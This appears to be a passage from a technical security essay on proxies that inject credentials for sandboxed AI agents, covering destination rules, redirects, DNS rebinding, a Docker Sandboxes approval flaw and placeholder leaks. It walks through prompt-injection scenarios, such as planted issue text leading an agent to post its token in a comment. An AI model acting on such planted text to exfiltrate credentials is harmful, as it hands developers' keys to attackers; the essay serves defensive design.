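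The proxy can avoid all of these problems by using one name throughout. It takes the name from the `CONNECT` line, or from the URL if the request is plain HTTP. It compares that name with the credential's list, resolves the name to an address, sends the name in the TLS handshake, checks the server's certificate against it and writes it into the `Host` header. If the agent supplied a different name anywhere, the proxy refuses the request. It repeats the comparison for every request because one connection can carry several. Docker's proxy controls the `Host` header itself, and the command-line tool rejects custom secrets in that header.

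Cloudflare publishes an example handler that reads the hostname from a request's URL, compares it with a list and then passes the same request to `fetch`, so the check and the connection use the same hostname. However, the handler compares only the hostname, and Cloudflare's handlers receive plain HTTP traffic as well as HTTPS. An operator who adapts this code to inject credentials should also check the scheme and port.

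Some proxies catch connections that the sandbox opens directly, without a `CONNECT` line. The agent's software has already looked up an address by then, and the proxy learns the hostname from the handshake. It is better for the proxy to look up the name again, because if it connected to the address the agent chose, only the certificate check would protect the credential. Infisical's version for personal computers avoids this problem by blocking DNS inside the sandbox and having tools pass a hostname to the proxy, which looks it up outside.

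### When two programs read a URL differently

Using one name throughout is harder if one program opens the connection and another looks up the secret. Git works this way. It asks a separate program, called a credential helper, for the password to a server, in a short message like this:

```
protocol=https
host=github.com
```

Git (2020) disclosed that a specially written URL could corrupt this message (CVE-2020-5260). An encoded newline in the URL added an extra line to the message, which the helper read as an instruction from Git. Git would then connect to one server but send it the password the helper had looked up for another. An attacker could choose both servers. The victim had to clone the malicious URL, which would have looked suspicious to a person. The Git project thought the attack would likely come through software that clones URLs the user does not see, such as submodules (repositories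 nested inside other repositories) and package systems.

The helper relied on the text of the message. It should have received only the host that Git was about to contact, and nothing from the rest of the URL. Git released fixed versions on 14 April 2020. They forbid a newline in any value Git passes to a helper, according to a notice on Openwall's mailing list (2020).

A proxy that gets its credentials from a separate vault should parse the URL once and give the vault the scheme, host and port as separate fields. If the vault receives the whole URL and parses it again, its result may differ from the proxy's.

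A single program can also misread a URL if it searches the text without parsing it. The LiteLLM gateway used to identify a model provider by looking for a known string anywhere in the URL. But `api.openai.com` can appear in the path of a URL on a different server, or at the start of a longer hostname that somebody else owns. LiteLLM's *v1.84.0* describes the replacement, which compares the parsed hostname, then matches the path by whole segments.

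Regular expressions create the same risk. LiteLLM's *Clientside LLM Credentials* explains how an operator can let callers choose a provider's address if it matches a pattern. The example pattern fixes the beginning and end of the address, with `.*` in between. Because `.*` also matches slashes, an address on an unrelated server can fit the pattern if its path ends with the right text. Since version 1.84.0, LiteLLM has dropped stored credentials from such requests, so the operator's key should be safe, but the pattern still does not restrict the host as was probably intended.

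Even a correctly parsed name can have several spellings. Before comparing it with the list, the proxy should convert it to lower case, remove a final dot, fill in the default port and convert international characters to their ASCII form. It should reject URLs that contain control characters or a username before the host, because different programs are particularly likely to parse those differently.

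### Checks that cover only one route

NVD's *CVE-2024-6587 Detail* (2024) describes a flaw in LiteLLM 1.38.10 that let anyone calling its chat endpoint set the `api_base` parameter, which is the address of the model provider. LiteLLM sent the request to that address along with the operator's OpenAI key, so a caller who supplied the address of their own server received the key. LiteLLM should have checked whether the operator had configured the key for that address. It announced the fix in its notes for version 1.44.9, which state that clients can no longer set `api_base` or `base_url`.

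The fix looked for these parameters only at the top level of a request. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports that another endpoint, used to test connections, accepted one of them nested a level deeper. The caller could also name an environment variable on the server, and LiteLLM would send the variable's value to the caller's address as the key. Zenity Labs reproduced the theft on versions 1.74.0, 1.81.0 and 1.82.0. The earliest of these came about thirty minor versions after the original fix. The attack worked if the operator had set no master key for LiteLLM or had kept the example key from the documentation.

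Attackers were using this second route in 2026. Between 7 April and 1 June, Zenity Labs' honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) received 2,721 hostile requests from 21 addresses. Of these, 2,704 went to the connection-test endpoint and 16 to the chat endpoint that the original fix protects. Most of the traffic seemed to come from one automated tool. By version 1.83.14, released on 27 April, LiteLLM had stopped accepting references to environment variables in requests, which blocked this method of theft without checking the destination.

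LiteLLM version 1.84.0 came closer to a destination rule by removing the operator's credentials before forwarding a request if the caller has changed the provider's address. The same release blocked nine more fields that callers could use to redirect traffic, including the addresses of storage, logging and Slack services. Blocking fields works only if the developers find every one, whereas removing the credentials can protect them even when the caller uses a field the developers missed, provided that the code that detects the change sees the final address.

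n8n, a tool for automating workflows, had the same trouble with a restriction that was already there. Its users can share a credential with colleagues who may use it but not see it, much as an agent uses a token through a proxy. A setting called "Allowed HTTP Request Domains" restricts where n8n may send such a credential. In 2026, several advisories described parts of n8n that ignored the setting:

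- In May, CIRCL's *GHSA-3875-8GCX-7V46* (2026) reported that an endpoint for loading a node's options sent credentials to hosts outside the list. (A node is one step in an n8n workflow.)
- In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59207* (2026) reported the same gap in n8n's AI Agents feature. A user could point a tool at their own server and receive the secret. The tool used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Corgea's *n8n* adds that the flaw affected only installations where an administrator had switched on the AI Agents module.
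- Later that month, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65596* (2026) covered the node for GraphQL, a query language for web services. It lacked the check that the ordinary HTTP Request node performed.
- On the same day, GitLab's *GHSA-64xh-79j6-r5v8* (2026) listed several AI nodes that skipped the check if the user supplied a base URL. Rapid7 gives 2.32.1 as the fixed version.

Each part of n8n that could contact a server needed its own check, and these parts did not have one. Putting the check in the single piece of code that opens connections would be safer, because a new feature could not leave it out. A credential-injecting proxy is well placed to do this because all the agent's authenticated traffic passes through it. The proxy's own features, such as connection tests and token refreshes, have to go through the same code.

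The same mistake can occur when a tool checks a setting entered one way but not another. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-81101* describes a command-line tool that stored an access token and the address of its service. If the user set the address through an environment variable, the tool accepted only the vendor's own hosts over HTTPS, but if the user set it with the `configure` command, the tool accepted any address and sent the token there on every later run. Version 0.2.5 applies the existing check to both methods.

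### Redirects to another host

A redirect gives the new address in the `Location` header, and many HTTP clients request that address automatically. The client may then send the original headers, including the credential, to a server that the user never chose.

curl's *HTTP authentication leak in redirects* (2018) describes how this happened in curl, one of the most widely used HTTP programs. If a user supplied an `Authorization` header and told curl to follow redirects, curl sent the header to every host in the chain. It trusted the address in `Location`, which the first server had written, when it should have compared the new host with the original one. The flaw (CVE-2018-1000007) was present in the first version of the code that the project has on record. Version 7.58.0 sends the header only to the original host unless the user asks for the old behaviour with the option `--location-trusted`.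 The advisory describes a comparison of hosts, whereas the destination rule would also stop a redirect from `https` to `http` on the same host.

Behind a credential-injecting proxy, whether a redirect exposes the real credential depends on which program follows it. If the agent's tool follows the redirect, it can repeat at most a placeholder, and the new request goes through the proxy, which checks it afresh. If the proxy's own HTTP library follows the redirect before replying to the agent, the library may repeat the real credential, as curl did.

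The proxy should turn off automatic redirects in its HTTP library, return each redirect to the agent, and treat the agent's next request as a new one. This rarely interferes with legitimate use. For example, a provider that keeps files on a separate storage server can redirect the client to a temporary link that works without the credential.

### Wildcards and rented names

Wildcards are convenient when a provider spreads its service over many hosts. In Docker's custom secrets, `*` matches one label (a dot-separated part of a hostname), so `*.example.com` covers `api.example.com`. A double asterisk matches any number of labels, so `**.example.com` also covers `v2.api.example.com`.

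Either pattern includes hosts that do not exist yet. Anyone who can create a name that fits the pattern can set up a server there and receive the credential. Hosting companies offer such names to their customers. Vercel, for example, gives its customers' projects names under `vercel.app`, and a customer's code can read the headers of any request it receives. A rule for `*.vercel.app` would therefore let the proxy send a credential to any Vercel customer. If a company stops using a hosting service but leaves the DNS record in place, someone else may also be able to claim the old name and receive the credential.

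A wildcard is safe only if the provider controls every server whose name could match it, now and later. If the operator cannot be sure of that, the list should contain only exact names, which are the only entries fnox allows.

The code that interprets wildcards can also have bugs. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25631* (2026) describes a flaw in n8n's HTTP Request node, the one that did enforce the list of allowed domains. The flaw could send credentials to unintended domains if their lists contained wildcards. GCVE's *GHSA-2XCX-75H9-VR9H* (2026) lists 1.121.0 as the fixed version and recommends that anyone who can't upgrade replace the wildcards with explicit domains.

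A list of exact names can still be long. The six domains of Docker's `github` service also include `gist.github.com`, `copilot.github.com` and `api.githubcopilot.com`. Strangers can publish files on `gist.github.com` and `raw.githubusercontent.com`, but unlike someone who rents a name under `vercel.app`, someone who publishes a file there never sees the token, because GitHub's servers receive the request and return the file.

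The agent that comments on issues needs only `api.github.com`. Each further domain adds servers that could log or mishandle the token, with no benefit to this agent. Docker leaves out `npm.pkg.github.com`, GitHub's registry for JavaScript packages. A user who needs private packages adds a custom secret for that one host and can limit it to one sandbox. The other five domains could work the same way, though users who want several GitHub features would have more to set up.

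### Plain HTTP and unverified certificates

Without TLS, the proxy cannot verify which server it has reached, and anyone on the route can read the credential. An agent influenced by planted text could try to exploit this by changing `https` to `http` in an otherwise correct address. A rule that lists only the hostname would allow the change.

Docker's proxy forwards plain HTTP requests without adding a credential. It does not remove one that the agent's software supplied, so a token from another source could still cross the network unencrypted. But when a client exchanges one token for another through Docker's managed login, the proxy rejects plain HTTP requests with a 403 error, both at the first sign-in and when the client renews a token.

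fnox refuses plain HTTP requests to matched hosts entirely. Refusing has a practical advantage over forwarding without a credential, because the user sees at once that the address is wrong. With forwarding, the provider may return a confusing authentication error, and the body of the request has already crossed the network in readable form.

Encryption alone is not enough, since a TLS connection can use a certificate that doesn't prove the server's identity. varlock's *Credential proxy* describes a tool similar to fnox that injects secrets only if the server's certificate chains to a public certificate authority, so it rejects servers with self-signed certificates. This also excludes some legitimate destinations, such as a company's internal GitLab server with a certificate from the company's own authority. A proxy that has to support such a server should trust the company's authority for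 that hostname only. Otherwise, whoever controls that authority could impersonate other hosts, such as GitHub, to the proxy.

### DNS answers that change or point inside the network

Certificate verification also protects the credential if DNS gives a wrong answer. If an attacker makes `api.github.com` point to another machine, that machine has no valid certificate for the name, so the handshake fails before the proxy sends any headers.

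A wrong answer can still endanger other systems, because the proxy can often reach places the agent cannot. These include services on the proxy's own machine, at loopback addresses such as 127.0.0.1, and servers on the company's private network. On a cloud machine they also include the metadata service at 169.254.169.254, which can issue temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. A program in the sandbox can send the proxy a request for a hostname the attacker owns, and the attacker can point that name to one of these addresses.

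An attacker can get past an advance address check with DNS rebinding, returning a harmless public address for the check and an internal one when the proxy connects. To prevent this, the proxy should look up the name once, reject the answer if it contains an internal address, and connect to the address it checked. Operators can add exceptions for internal servers they want the agent to use.

Zenity Labs also recommends a firewall rule that stops LiteLLM's machine from sending model traffic to loopback, private or metadata addresses. Zenity's honeypots recorded 14 requests meant to direct LiteLLM to the metadata service. The need for these measures also depends on how the proxy treats unlisted hosts. By default, fnox's proxy refuses any hostname without a rule, including an attacker's. varlock by default lets unlisted traffic through without a credential, which protects the credential but allows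 requests to reach internal addresses unless something else blocks them.

A credential can also leak to an internal address. Vulners' *CVE-2026-53827 OpenClaw < 2026.5.2* describes a flaw in the agent software OpenClaw, which forwarded messages with its gateway credentials. Model-controlled data could set the destination to a loopback address, where an attacker could intercept them. A proxy should not assume that a program is trustworthy because it runs on the same machine.

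DNS rebinding can also work in the other direction, against a helper program that listens for connections on a developer's computer. The developer opens the attacker's web page, and the attacker then points the page's hostname to 127.0.0.1. The browser still treats the helper as part of the attacker's site, so it lets the page read the helper's replies. OSV's *CVE-2026-55837* describes this flaw in dbt-mcp, which connects agents to the dbt data platform. Its helper accepted any `Host` header, so an attacker could steal tokens that gave access to the victim's dbt account. Another program on the same computer could request the tokens without DNS rebinding. Version 1.20.0 fixes the flaw.

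A local proxy should therefore reject requests with an unexpected `Host` header and require each client to authenticate. The header check helps against malicious web pages because the browser sets the header and the page cannot change it. A program in the sandbox can set any `Host` header, so the proxy needs authentication to protect against forged requests from such programs.

### A separate login host

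Some services send clients to a different host to log in. Docker gives the example of a company that runs its own GitLab server and stores software images in a registry at `registry.example.com`. When a client contacts the registry without logging in, the registry replies with a login address, `https://gitlab.example.com/jwt/auth`. The client sends its long-lived credential to that address and receives a token for the registry.

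The login address comes from the registry's reply. If the proxy sent the credential wherever the reply directed, an attacker who had taken over the registry could name their own server and collect the credential. The destination rule prevents this only if replies cannot add entries to the credential's list of allowed destinations.

By default, Docker's proxy accepts a login address only if it is on the registry's own host or fits one of a few built-in relationships, such as the one between Docker Hub and its login host. For any other host, the operator has to specify the address in advance with `--registry-auth-endpoint`. The address in the registry's reply must then use HTTPS and match the specified host and path exactly, so `/jwt/auth/` does not match `/jwt/auth`. The client may still add the usual parameters that say which service and permissions it wants.

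Docker matches the path because the credential is valuable and the login service needs it at only one address. Elsewhere on `gitlab.example.com`, the same credential might let the client change a project. The login service returns a token, a second credential that the client uses at `registry.example.com`, so the token needs its own list. If both credentials shared one list of two hosts, the proxy could send the long-lived credential to the registry, which the separate login was meant to prevent.

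LiteLLM has to allow a wider range of login hosts when it connects to MCP servers, because many of these servers rely on large login providers such as Google, Okta or GitHub. It finds the provider by following addresses that the MCP server supplies. Since version 1.84.0, it has fetched login information from the MCP server's own host without following redirects, and has checked addresses on other hosts against its general URL policy. That policy can block internal addresses, but any public login host may pass. This check is reasonable for fetching public information about how to log in. Before LiteLLM or any other proxy sends a stored credential to the login host, it should require an address that the operator has approved for that credential, as Docker does.

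## When an approved destination changes

A list of approved destinations protects a credential only if the proxy checks the list each time it sends the credential. Between September and November 2026, Docker Sandboxes asked developers to approve such a list before a third-party kit could use their keys, but its proxy did not check the list and sent the key wherever the kit's current version specified.

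### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

A developer can fetch a kit from a registry, a Git repository or a local folder. The kit names the services the agent must log in to, the domains that should receive each credential and the header that carries it, so the kit's author writes the destination rule. On 15 September 2026, Docker released version 0.43.0, which added a step for the developer to approve that rule. If the developer approves it, Docker saves the service's name and the domains in a record it calls a binding.

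Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that the proxy never read those domains back. He published the flaw in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* on 30 November 2026, the day Docker released a fix. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes his test, which used a dummy key and a server on his own machine:

1. He approved a kit that asked for the Anthropic key and named `api.anthropic.com` as its only destination.
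2. He replaced the kit, at the same reference, with a version that named his test server.
3. He created a new sandbox. Docker found an existing approval for the service `anthropic` and showed no prompt.
4. The proxy put the dummy key into a request to the test server, which received it in readable form.

Deleting the sandbox did not cancel the approval. The new version of the kit could also add its own server to the list of hosts the sandbox may contact, again without a prompt. Keeping that list separate from the credential's list did not help, because the kit's author wrote both.

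The attacker only has to control the kit, either by writing it or by taking over the place it is stored, and needs no planted text or access to the developer's computer. According to Docker's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), the attack works only if the developer approved the service earlier and then launches the modified kit.

The flaw affects every version from 0.43.0 up to but not including 0.55.0, on macOS, Windows and Linux. Thirteen built-in services share the faulty code: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. Kennedy tested only Anthropic and studied only the local product. Nobody has established whether Docker's cloud sandboxes ever had the same problem.

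Kennedy and Docker disagree about how serious the flaw is. Under version 4.0 of CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10, Kennedy scores it 6.9 and Docker scores it 5.6, both medium. Under the older version 3.1, Kennedy scores it 8.2, which is high. Docker's score leaves out harm to systems beyond Docker Sandboxes, such as the victim's account with the provider. That is the main harm to a developer. Docker makes stored keys available to every sandbox on the machine by default, so the attacker gets the same key that the developer's other projects use.

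### An approval attached to a name

The developer had approved `api.anthropic.com`, but the proxy checked only for an approval of `anthropic`. *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Docker tied the approval to the service's name rather than to the kit or its version. The name covered whatever domains the current kit listed, so the kit's author could change the approved domains without changing the recorded approval.

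Docker classifies the flaw as CWE-863, the standard category for incorrect authorisation, in which a program makes a check but gets it wrong. This kind of error is easy to miss in testing. As long as the kit stays the same, checking the service's name gives the same decision as checking the approved domains, so a tester who approves a kit and runs it sees the correct result.

The contents of a kit can also change while the reference to it stays the same, if that reference is a tag, branch or folder. Endor Labs advises developers to review a kit if they run it repeatedly from such a reference. Developers can avoid the problem by fetching the kit by its cryptographic hash, since any change to the contents produces a different hash. However, somebody then has to update the hash for every new version, even one that only fixes a spelling mistake.

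Docker Sandboxes had an earlier flaw with a similar cause. The product blocks ICMP, the protocol behind the `ping` command, to stop a sandbox from contacting arbitrary machines. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), Docker applied the block when it created a sandbox's network but not when it rebuilt the network after a restart. In both cases, the software applied the restriction correctly at first but failed to apply it later.

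### Checking the approval at every use

The remedy is to store what the developer actually approved and compare each request with it:

> The proxy attaches credential *C* to a request only if the operator's stored approval for *C* includes that request's destination. Nobody but the operator can add a destination to the approval, whether by updating a kit or by changing what a name refers to.

The faulty proxy checked that a record for the service existed and then allowed every destination that the kit's current version requested. A correct proxy allows a requested destination only if the developer approved it for that credential. In Kennedy's test, the developer had approved only `api.anthropic.com` and the kit requested only the test server, so with a correct proxy the key would have stayed on the host.

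If *K* contains a destination missing from *A*, the proxy should ask the developer before using it and keep to the old approval in the meantime. Replacing `api.example.com` with `*.example.com` counts as an addition, even though the list still has one entry. A kit that drops a destination needs no new approval.

If *A* is empty, the proxy should not send the credential anywhere. Some programs treat an empty list as having no restrictions, and under that convention a half-written file would permit every destination.

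Version 0.55.0 follows these rules. The Chinese technology site IT之家, summarising a report by BleepingComputer, says that kits must now keep to the approved destinations when they inject a credential, and that Docker treats a record with no destinations as missing. Docker documents the file that holds the approvals. For the agent that comments on issues, a developer could write this entry by hand:

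```
bindings:
  github:
    apiKey:
      domains: [api.github.com]
```

If the kit also requests `github.com`, Docker prompts the developer to approve the addition. When a missing approval blocks a credential, the proxy removes headers such as `Authorization` from the request. This also removes any custom secrets in those headers, but custom secrets in other headers still go through.

The file has a separate list for OAuth, a sign-in method in which the provider issues tokens to a program so that the program never handles the user's password. Approving a domain for an API key does not approve it for an OAuth token. A developer may have both for one service, in which case Docker uses the API key first and falls back on the OAuth token. With a single list, deleting the API key could cause the proxy to send the OAuth token to a domain that the developer had approved only for the key.

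Nobody can answer a prompt during an unattended run, such as an automated build. Without a saved approval, Docker starts the sandbox without the credential and prints a warning if the kit marks the credential as required. The job may later fail with a login error, but the credential stays where it is stored. To prevent this failure, the developer can run the kit once interactively or write the approval entry in advance.

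A safe default like this has to cover every agent. According to Docker's *github docker/sbx-releases v0.33.0-rc3*, one way of creating sandboxes enforced `credentials.failClosed` only for the Codex agent until this release extended it to all agents.

Kits that come with Docker Sandboxes need no approval. This is reasonable, because a developer who runs Docker's proxy already trusts Docker with the keys. A third-party kit that builds on one of Docker's agents does need approval for the credentials it inherits. Otherwise, an attacker could build a hostile kit on a trusted agent and use the agent's exemption.

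The repaired file still groups approvals by service, and the documented format has no field for the kit. A second kit could therefore apparently rely on the first one's approval if it asks for the same service and domains. The second kit's author could not redirect the key to another server, but could use it at GitHub through a kit the developer had never considered for that purpose. Recording the kit's identity with the service and domains would prevent this.

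### Who can write to the approval file

Docker keeps the approvals on the host, in `~/.config/sbx/credentials.yaml` on macOS and Linux. The file contains no secrets, but it is still worth protecting. Docker accepts entries added by hand, so a program that can write to the file can approve its own destinations.

The sandbox normally prevents the agent from writing there. Three flaws from 2026 show how that protection can fail:

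- In August, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) reported that code in a sandbox could write to a host directory that the operator had attached as read-only.
- In September, The Hacker News' *Docker* covered CVE-2026-77179, which let malicious code in a sandbox read or change files anywhere on a macOS host, with the rights of the account running the virtual machine.
- In November, stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* listed CVE-2026-103916. A malicious sandbox could plant a symbolic link (a file that points to another location), so that when the user later copied files with `sbx cp`, Docker wrote the sandbox's data outside the shared folder.

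The macOS flaw let hostile code edit the approvals directly. The `sbx cp` flaw could also allow this if the user ran a suitable copy command, and the read-only flaw could allow it if the operator had attached the directory containing the approvals file. Operators should therefore not share their configuration directories with a sandbox, even as read-only. Keeping the rules under a different user account or on another machine, as Infisical's shared proxy does, is safer because a program with access to the developer's files still can't change them.

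### Logging the injection

Docker's policy log recorded Kennedy's connection to the test server as allowed but did not show that the proxy had added a key, so an administrator reading the log later would have found nothing unusual.

Anyone who used third-party kits during the eleven weeks between the two releases can check the log for connections to unfamiliar servers, but because of this omission they cannot tell whether a connection carried their key. PCQuest advises them to monitor API usage, bills and repository activity, and to replace any key that may have leaked. When The Hacker News published its article on 1 December, nobody had reported an attack that used the flaw, but this is only weak reassurance because a victim would have had little evidence to find.

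For each injection, the log should record which credential the proxy attached, the server it connected to and the approval that permitted it. For the agent in the GitHub example, an entry might look like this:

```
sandbox=docs-agent  kit=<hash>  credential=github  type=api-key
destination=https://api.github.com:443  approval=github/apiKey
```

With entries like this, an operator can list every server that has received a key, or set an alert for the first time a key goes somewhere new. In August 2026, Docker announced that organisations could stream every policy decision to their security monitoring system. Streaming makes the log easier to search, but it helps with a stolen key only if the entries record credential injections.

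Logging does not prevent the theft. By the time an alert arrives, the attacker has the key, and the operator can only revoke it and look for damage.

### Prompts, fixed rules and proposals

Kennedy's attack worked because Docker prompted the developer too rarely. But people who see many similar prompts learn to accept them without reading. An agent may send hundreds of requests in an hour, and nobody will consider each one carefully. Prompting only when a kit requires a new destination keeps prompts rare.

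The prompt must also give the developer enough information to decide. "Allow this kit to use `anthropic`?" is a poor question because it leaves out the destination. A better prompt lists the domains already approved and marks the new one. Docker's prompt defaults to refusal, so a developer who presses Enter out of habit does not give the key away. A developer may still accept a hostile domain whose name resembles the provider's.

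Even an accurate approval prompt can mislead if something outside it affects the result. Docker describes a flaw in the code editor Cursor that allowed planted text to change environment variables without the developer seeing. When the developer then approved an ordinary command, `git branch`, the changed variables made it run the attacker's code. Similarly, a prompt to approve the use of a credential could show the right hostname while the request goes elsewhere, so the destination rule must still check the actual connection.

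Alternatively, the operator can write the rules in a file before the agent starts. A colleague can review the file, and the same rules work in unattended runs. An attacker cannot use planted text to pressure anyone into a quick decision, because requests outside the rules fail. Legitimate requests that the rules don't cover also fail until someone edits the file, so operators may allow more than they need to in order to avoid interruptions. Docker advises writing down what an agent may reach in a document that others can review, as reported in @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*. It also warns that a default-deny policy with a long list of exceptions is closer to default-allow than it appears.

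Fixed rules are the better starting point for a credential as powerful as a developer's GitHub token. The agent that comments on issues needs one destination, which is unlikely to change. Prompts are more useful while a developer is trying out a kit and does not yet know what it needs.

A tool can combine the two by letting the agent propose a rule. When the proxy refuses a request, the agent submits the destination and credential, and a person approves or rejects the proposal outside the sandbox. The operator doesn't have to work out the rule, but planted text can influence the proposal, including any reason the agent gives. The approval screen should therefore show the rule's fields as the proxy will enforce them, and label the agent's explanation as untrusted. The tool should also limit how many proposals an agent can submit, or an attacker could keep submitting them until someone approves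 one.

The tool must also freeze each proposal when the agent submits it. Otherwise, if the tool recorded only that a person had approved proposal 17, the agent could edit the proposal while the person was reading it and obtain a rule that nobody had seen. That would repeat Docker's mistake, with the proposal's number in place of the service's name.

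## Where in the request the credential may go, and how it can come back

Suppose the developer has approved `api.github.com` as the only destination for the GitHub token, and the proxy checks this on every request. The agent's `GITHUB_TOKEN` variable contains a placeholder. Text planted in issue 42 asks the agent to report its settings, so it includes the variable's value in a comment:

```
POST /repos/example-org/docs/issues/42/comments HTTP/1.1
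Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer <placeholder>
Content-Type: application/json

{"body": "GITHUB_TOKEN is <placeholder>"}
```

A proxy that replaces the placeholder wherever it appears writes the real token into both the header and the comment. GitHub checks the token in the header and stores the comment with the token in it. If the repository is public, anyone can read the token in the comment and use it from their own computer. If the repository is private, the agent can still fetch the comment and read the token. The destination rule does not prevent this, because the request goes to an approved server over a verified connection.

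### One named position

Varlock's *Proxy routing rules* describes the same leak by email, where an agent asks a mail service to send a message with the placeholder in its text. An attacker could do this with any approved service that stores or forwards text.

The leak can also happen without an attacker. Varlock notes that agents routinely quote their own environment variables in the conversation transcript, which they send to the model provider with every call. If one of those variables holds the placeholder for the provider's own key, a proxy that replaces placeholders in request bodies will put the real key into the model's context. The model may then repeat it in a file or a comment.

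The remedy is to bind each credential to a position in the request:

> The proxy writes credential *C* only in the position the operator has named for *C*, normally one header, and at most once per request. It never replaces a placeholder anywhere else.

For the agent that comments on issues, the rule allows the token only in the `Authorization` header. Allowing it in any header would be too broad, because some services store headers as content. Google Cloud Storage, for example, saves headers that begin with `x-goog-meta-` alongside an uploaded file and returns them when someone downloads it. Varlock also warns that some providers forward custom headers to other systems. Its own default is still broader than this rule. It allows one replacement in any header except those that are often logged or forwarded, such as `Cookie`, `Referer` and `User-Agent`, though the operator can narrow this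 to a single header.

Header injection satisfies the rule without further configuration. With Docker's built-in `github` service, the comment above would contain only a dummy value.

A proxy that uses placeholders also has to decide what to do when one appears in a part of the request where the credential isn't allowed. Forwarding the placeholder unchanged is safe because it isn't a real credential, and doing so lets the agent keep working when its transcript quotes the variable. Varlock does this and logs which secret the placeholder stands for and where in the request it appeared, so the operator can notice an agent probing for a leak.

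### Providers that expect the key elsewhere

Some providers require the key somewhere other than a header. FRED, the data service in the Corvic study, requires it in the query string, Telegram in the path, and some other services in the body. Each position exposes the key in a different way.

Query strings often end up in server logs and `Location` headers, so fnox recommends sending the key in a request header whenever the provider accepts it there. A safe proxy returns redirects to the agent, so if the provider copies the request's full URL, including the key, into the `Location` header, the agent receives the real key. To prevent this, fnox searches the response for the key in both raw and percent-encoded forms and replaces it with the placeholder.

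A key in the path can also end up in server logs and in error pages that repeat the address. The proxy's own log should record the path as the agent sent it, with the placeholder rather than the key. If the key contains a slash or a question mark, it can change where the request goes, because the provider may interpret the address differently than the proxy did when it checked its rule. Varlock refuses such a request with a 502 error.

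agentgateway, a program that turns an agent's tool calls into HTTP requests, had a related flaw (CVE-2026-29791). A value meant for one field of the request could spill into another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 0.12.0 percent-encodes the values it puts into paths and query strings, and stops tool arguments from replacing protected headers. A proxy that writes keys into URLs needs the same encoding. Otherwise, a key that contains `&` would end early and start a second parameter.

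The request body is the riskiest place for a credential because most services receive the content they store in the body. But some clients can only send the credential there. NVIDIA's *Manage providers* says that the proxy in OpenShell, the company's software for sandboxing agents, replaces placeholders in headers, query values and path segments but does not modify request bodies. NVIDIA's *Credential storage* describes an exception for the agent Hermes, which sends its key for the search service Tavily in a JSON field named `api_key`. A preset policy for Tavily turns on replacement in the body.

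If a key has to go in the body, the operator should name the exact field and limit the rule to the one path that needs it. The same field could hold a key at a login address and a public comment at another address. Varlock rejects a rule that simply allows the whole body. It requires a field name or, for formats it can't parse, an explicit `body:*`.

Infisical gives the operator a coarser choice of path, query, header or body, and replaces every occurrence in the selected parts. An operator who selected the body for a GitHub token would recreate the leak in the comment. Infisical's GitHub template avoids this by selecting only headers. Infisical's *How Agent Vault Works* introduces a newer product, which can also put a credential in the path or body.

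| Product | Positions an operator can allow | Placeholder in another position |
|---|---|---|
| Docker custom secrets | Named headers, or a default list of headers | Forwards it unchanged |
| fnox | One header or one query parameter per rule | Refuses the request if the rule uses a query parameter |
| varlock | Headers, the path, the query string or named body fields | Forwards it unchanged, but refuses the request if the stray copy is in a query string or body where the rule names a field |
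| Infisical secret substitution | Any combination of path, query, headers and body | Forwards it unchanged |

Docker's and fnox's designs are the safest of these for an agent that only calls GitHub, because neither can put the token into a comment. But they cannot work with Telegram or Tavily. Varlock works with both and still lets the operator name a single field, but it gives the operator more ways to get a rule wrong.

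Even in a named header, a plain text search misses the placeholder if the client has encoded it. HTTP Basic authentication, which Git commonly uses over HTTPS, joins a username and password with a colon and encodes the result in base64. OpenShell decodes the header, replaces the placeholder and encodes the header again. Varlock instead writes the entire header itself, as header injection does.

### Replies that repeat the credential

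A credential sent in the right header to the right server can still come back in the reply. Developers often build debugging endpoints that return the request they received, and some error messages quote its headers. The echo services in the Corvic study returned no credential because the vault had not sent them one. If an approved host had such an endpoint, its reply would contain the real token. Header injection and placeholder replacement are equally exposed to this.

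Docker tries to catch these leaks by masking. When its proxy has inserted a custom secret into a request, it searches the headers and body of the response and masks the secret before the response reaches the sandbox. It recognises four forms, shown here for the made-up secret `ab+/cd"9`:

| Form | Example | Where it might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `ab+/cd"9` | A plain-text error page |
| JSON-escaped | `ab+/cd\"9` | A JSON error message that quotes a header |
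| Percent-encoded | `ab%2B%2Fcd%229` | A link built from the request |
| Base64 | `YWIrL2NkIjk=` | A debugging record that stores raw bytes |

Docker also requires custom secrets to be at least eight characters long. A shorter value would be more likely to match unrelated text. Masking can still damage a legitimate response, and Docker warns that the client may be unable to read the result.

For these requests, the proxy returns a 502 error if the server sends a partial response. HTTP lets a client request a range of bytes from a file. If a log on the server contained the secret, a program in the sandbox could request everything up to the middle of the secret, and then the rest. Neither response would contain the whole secret, so the search would find nothing, but the program could join the two halves.

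The proxy also returns a 502 error if the response uses an encoding it does not support, such as an unknown compression format. Compression changes the bytes, so the proxy has to decompress the response before it can find the secret. If the proxy forwarded responses it could not decode, an attacker controlling the sandboxed program could request an unsupported format through the `Accept-Encoding` header and receive the secret undetected.

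varlock takes that risk. It forwards compressed responses, and any larger than 2 MB, without searching them, and acknowledges that the agent can always ask for compression. Permit.io's HTTP Egress Proxy, which *Security* documents, withholds compressed responses, as Docker does for the encodings it cannot handle. It also withholds any response that the server does not send in chunks.

Blocking is safer, but it causes ordinary downloads to fail, and operators may respond by turning the protection off. According to *Credentials & Connections*, Permit.io lets operators turn it off for individual credentials, and Permit.io's diagnostic command flags every credential that has it off. A proxy could avoid some of these failures by removing range requests and asking for uncompressed responses whenever it adds a credential. It would still need to block the response if the server ignored these changes.

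### Why masking cannot be a guarantee

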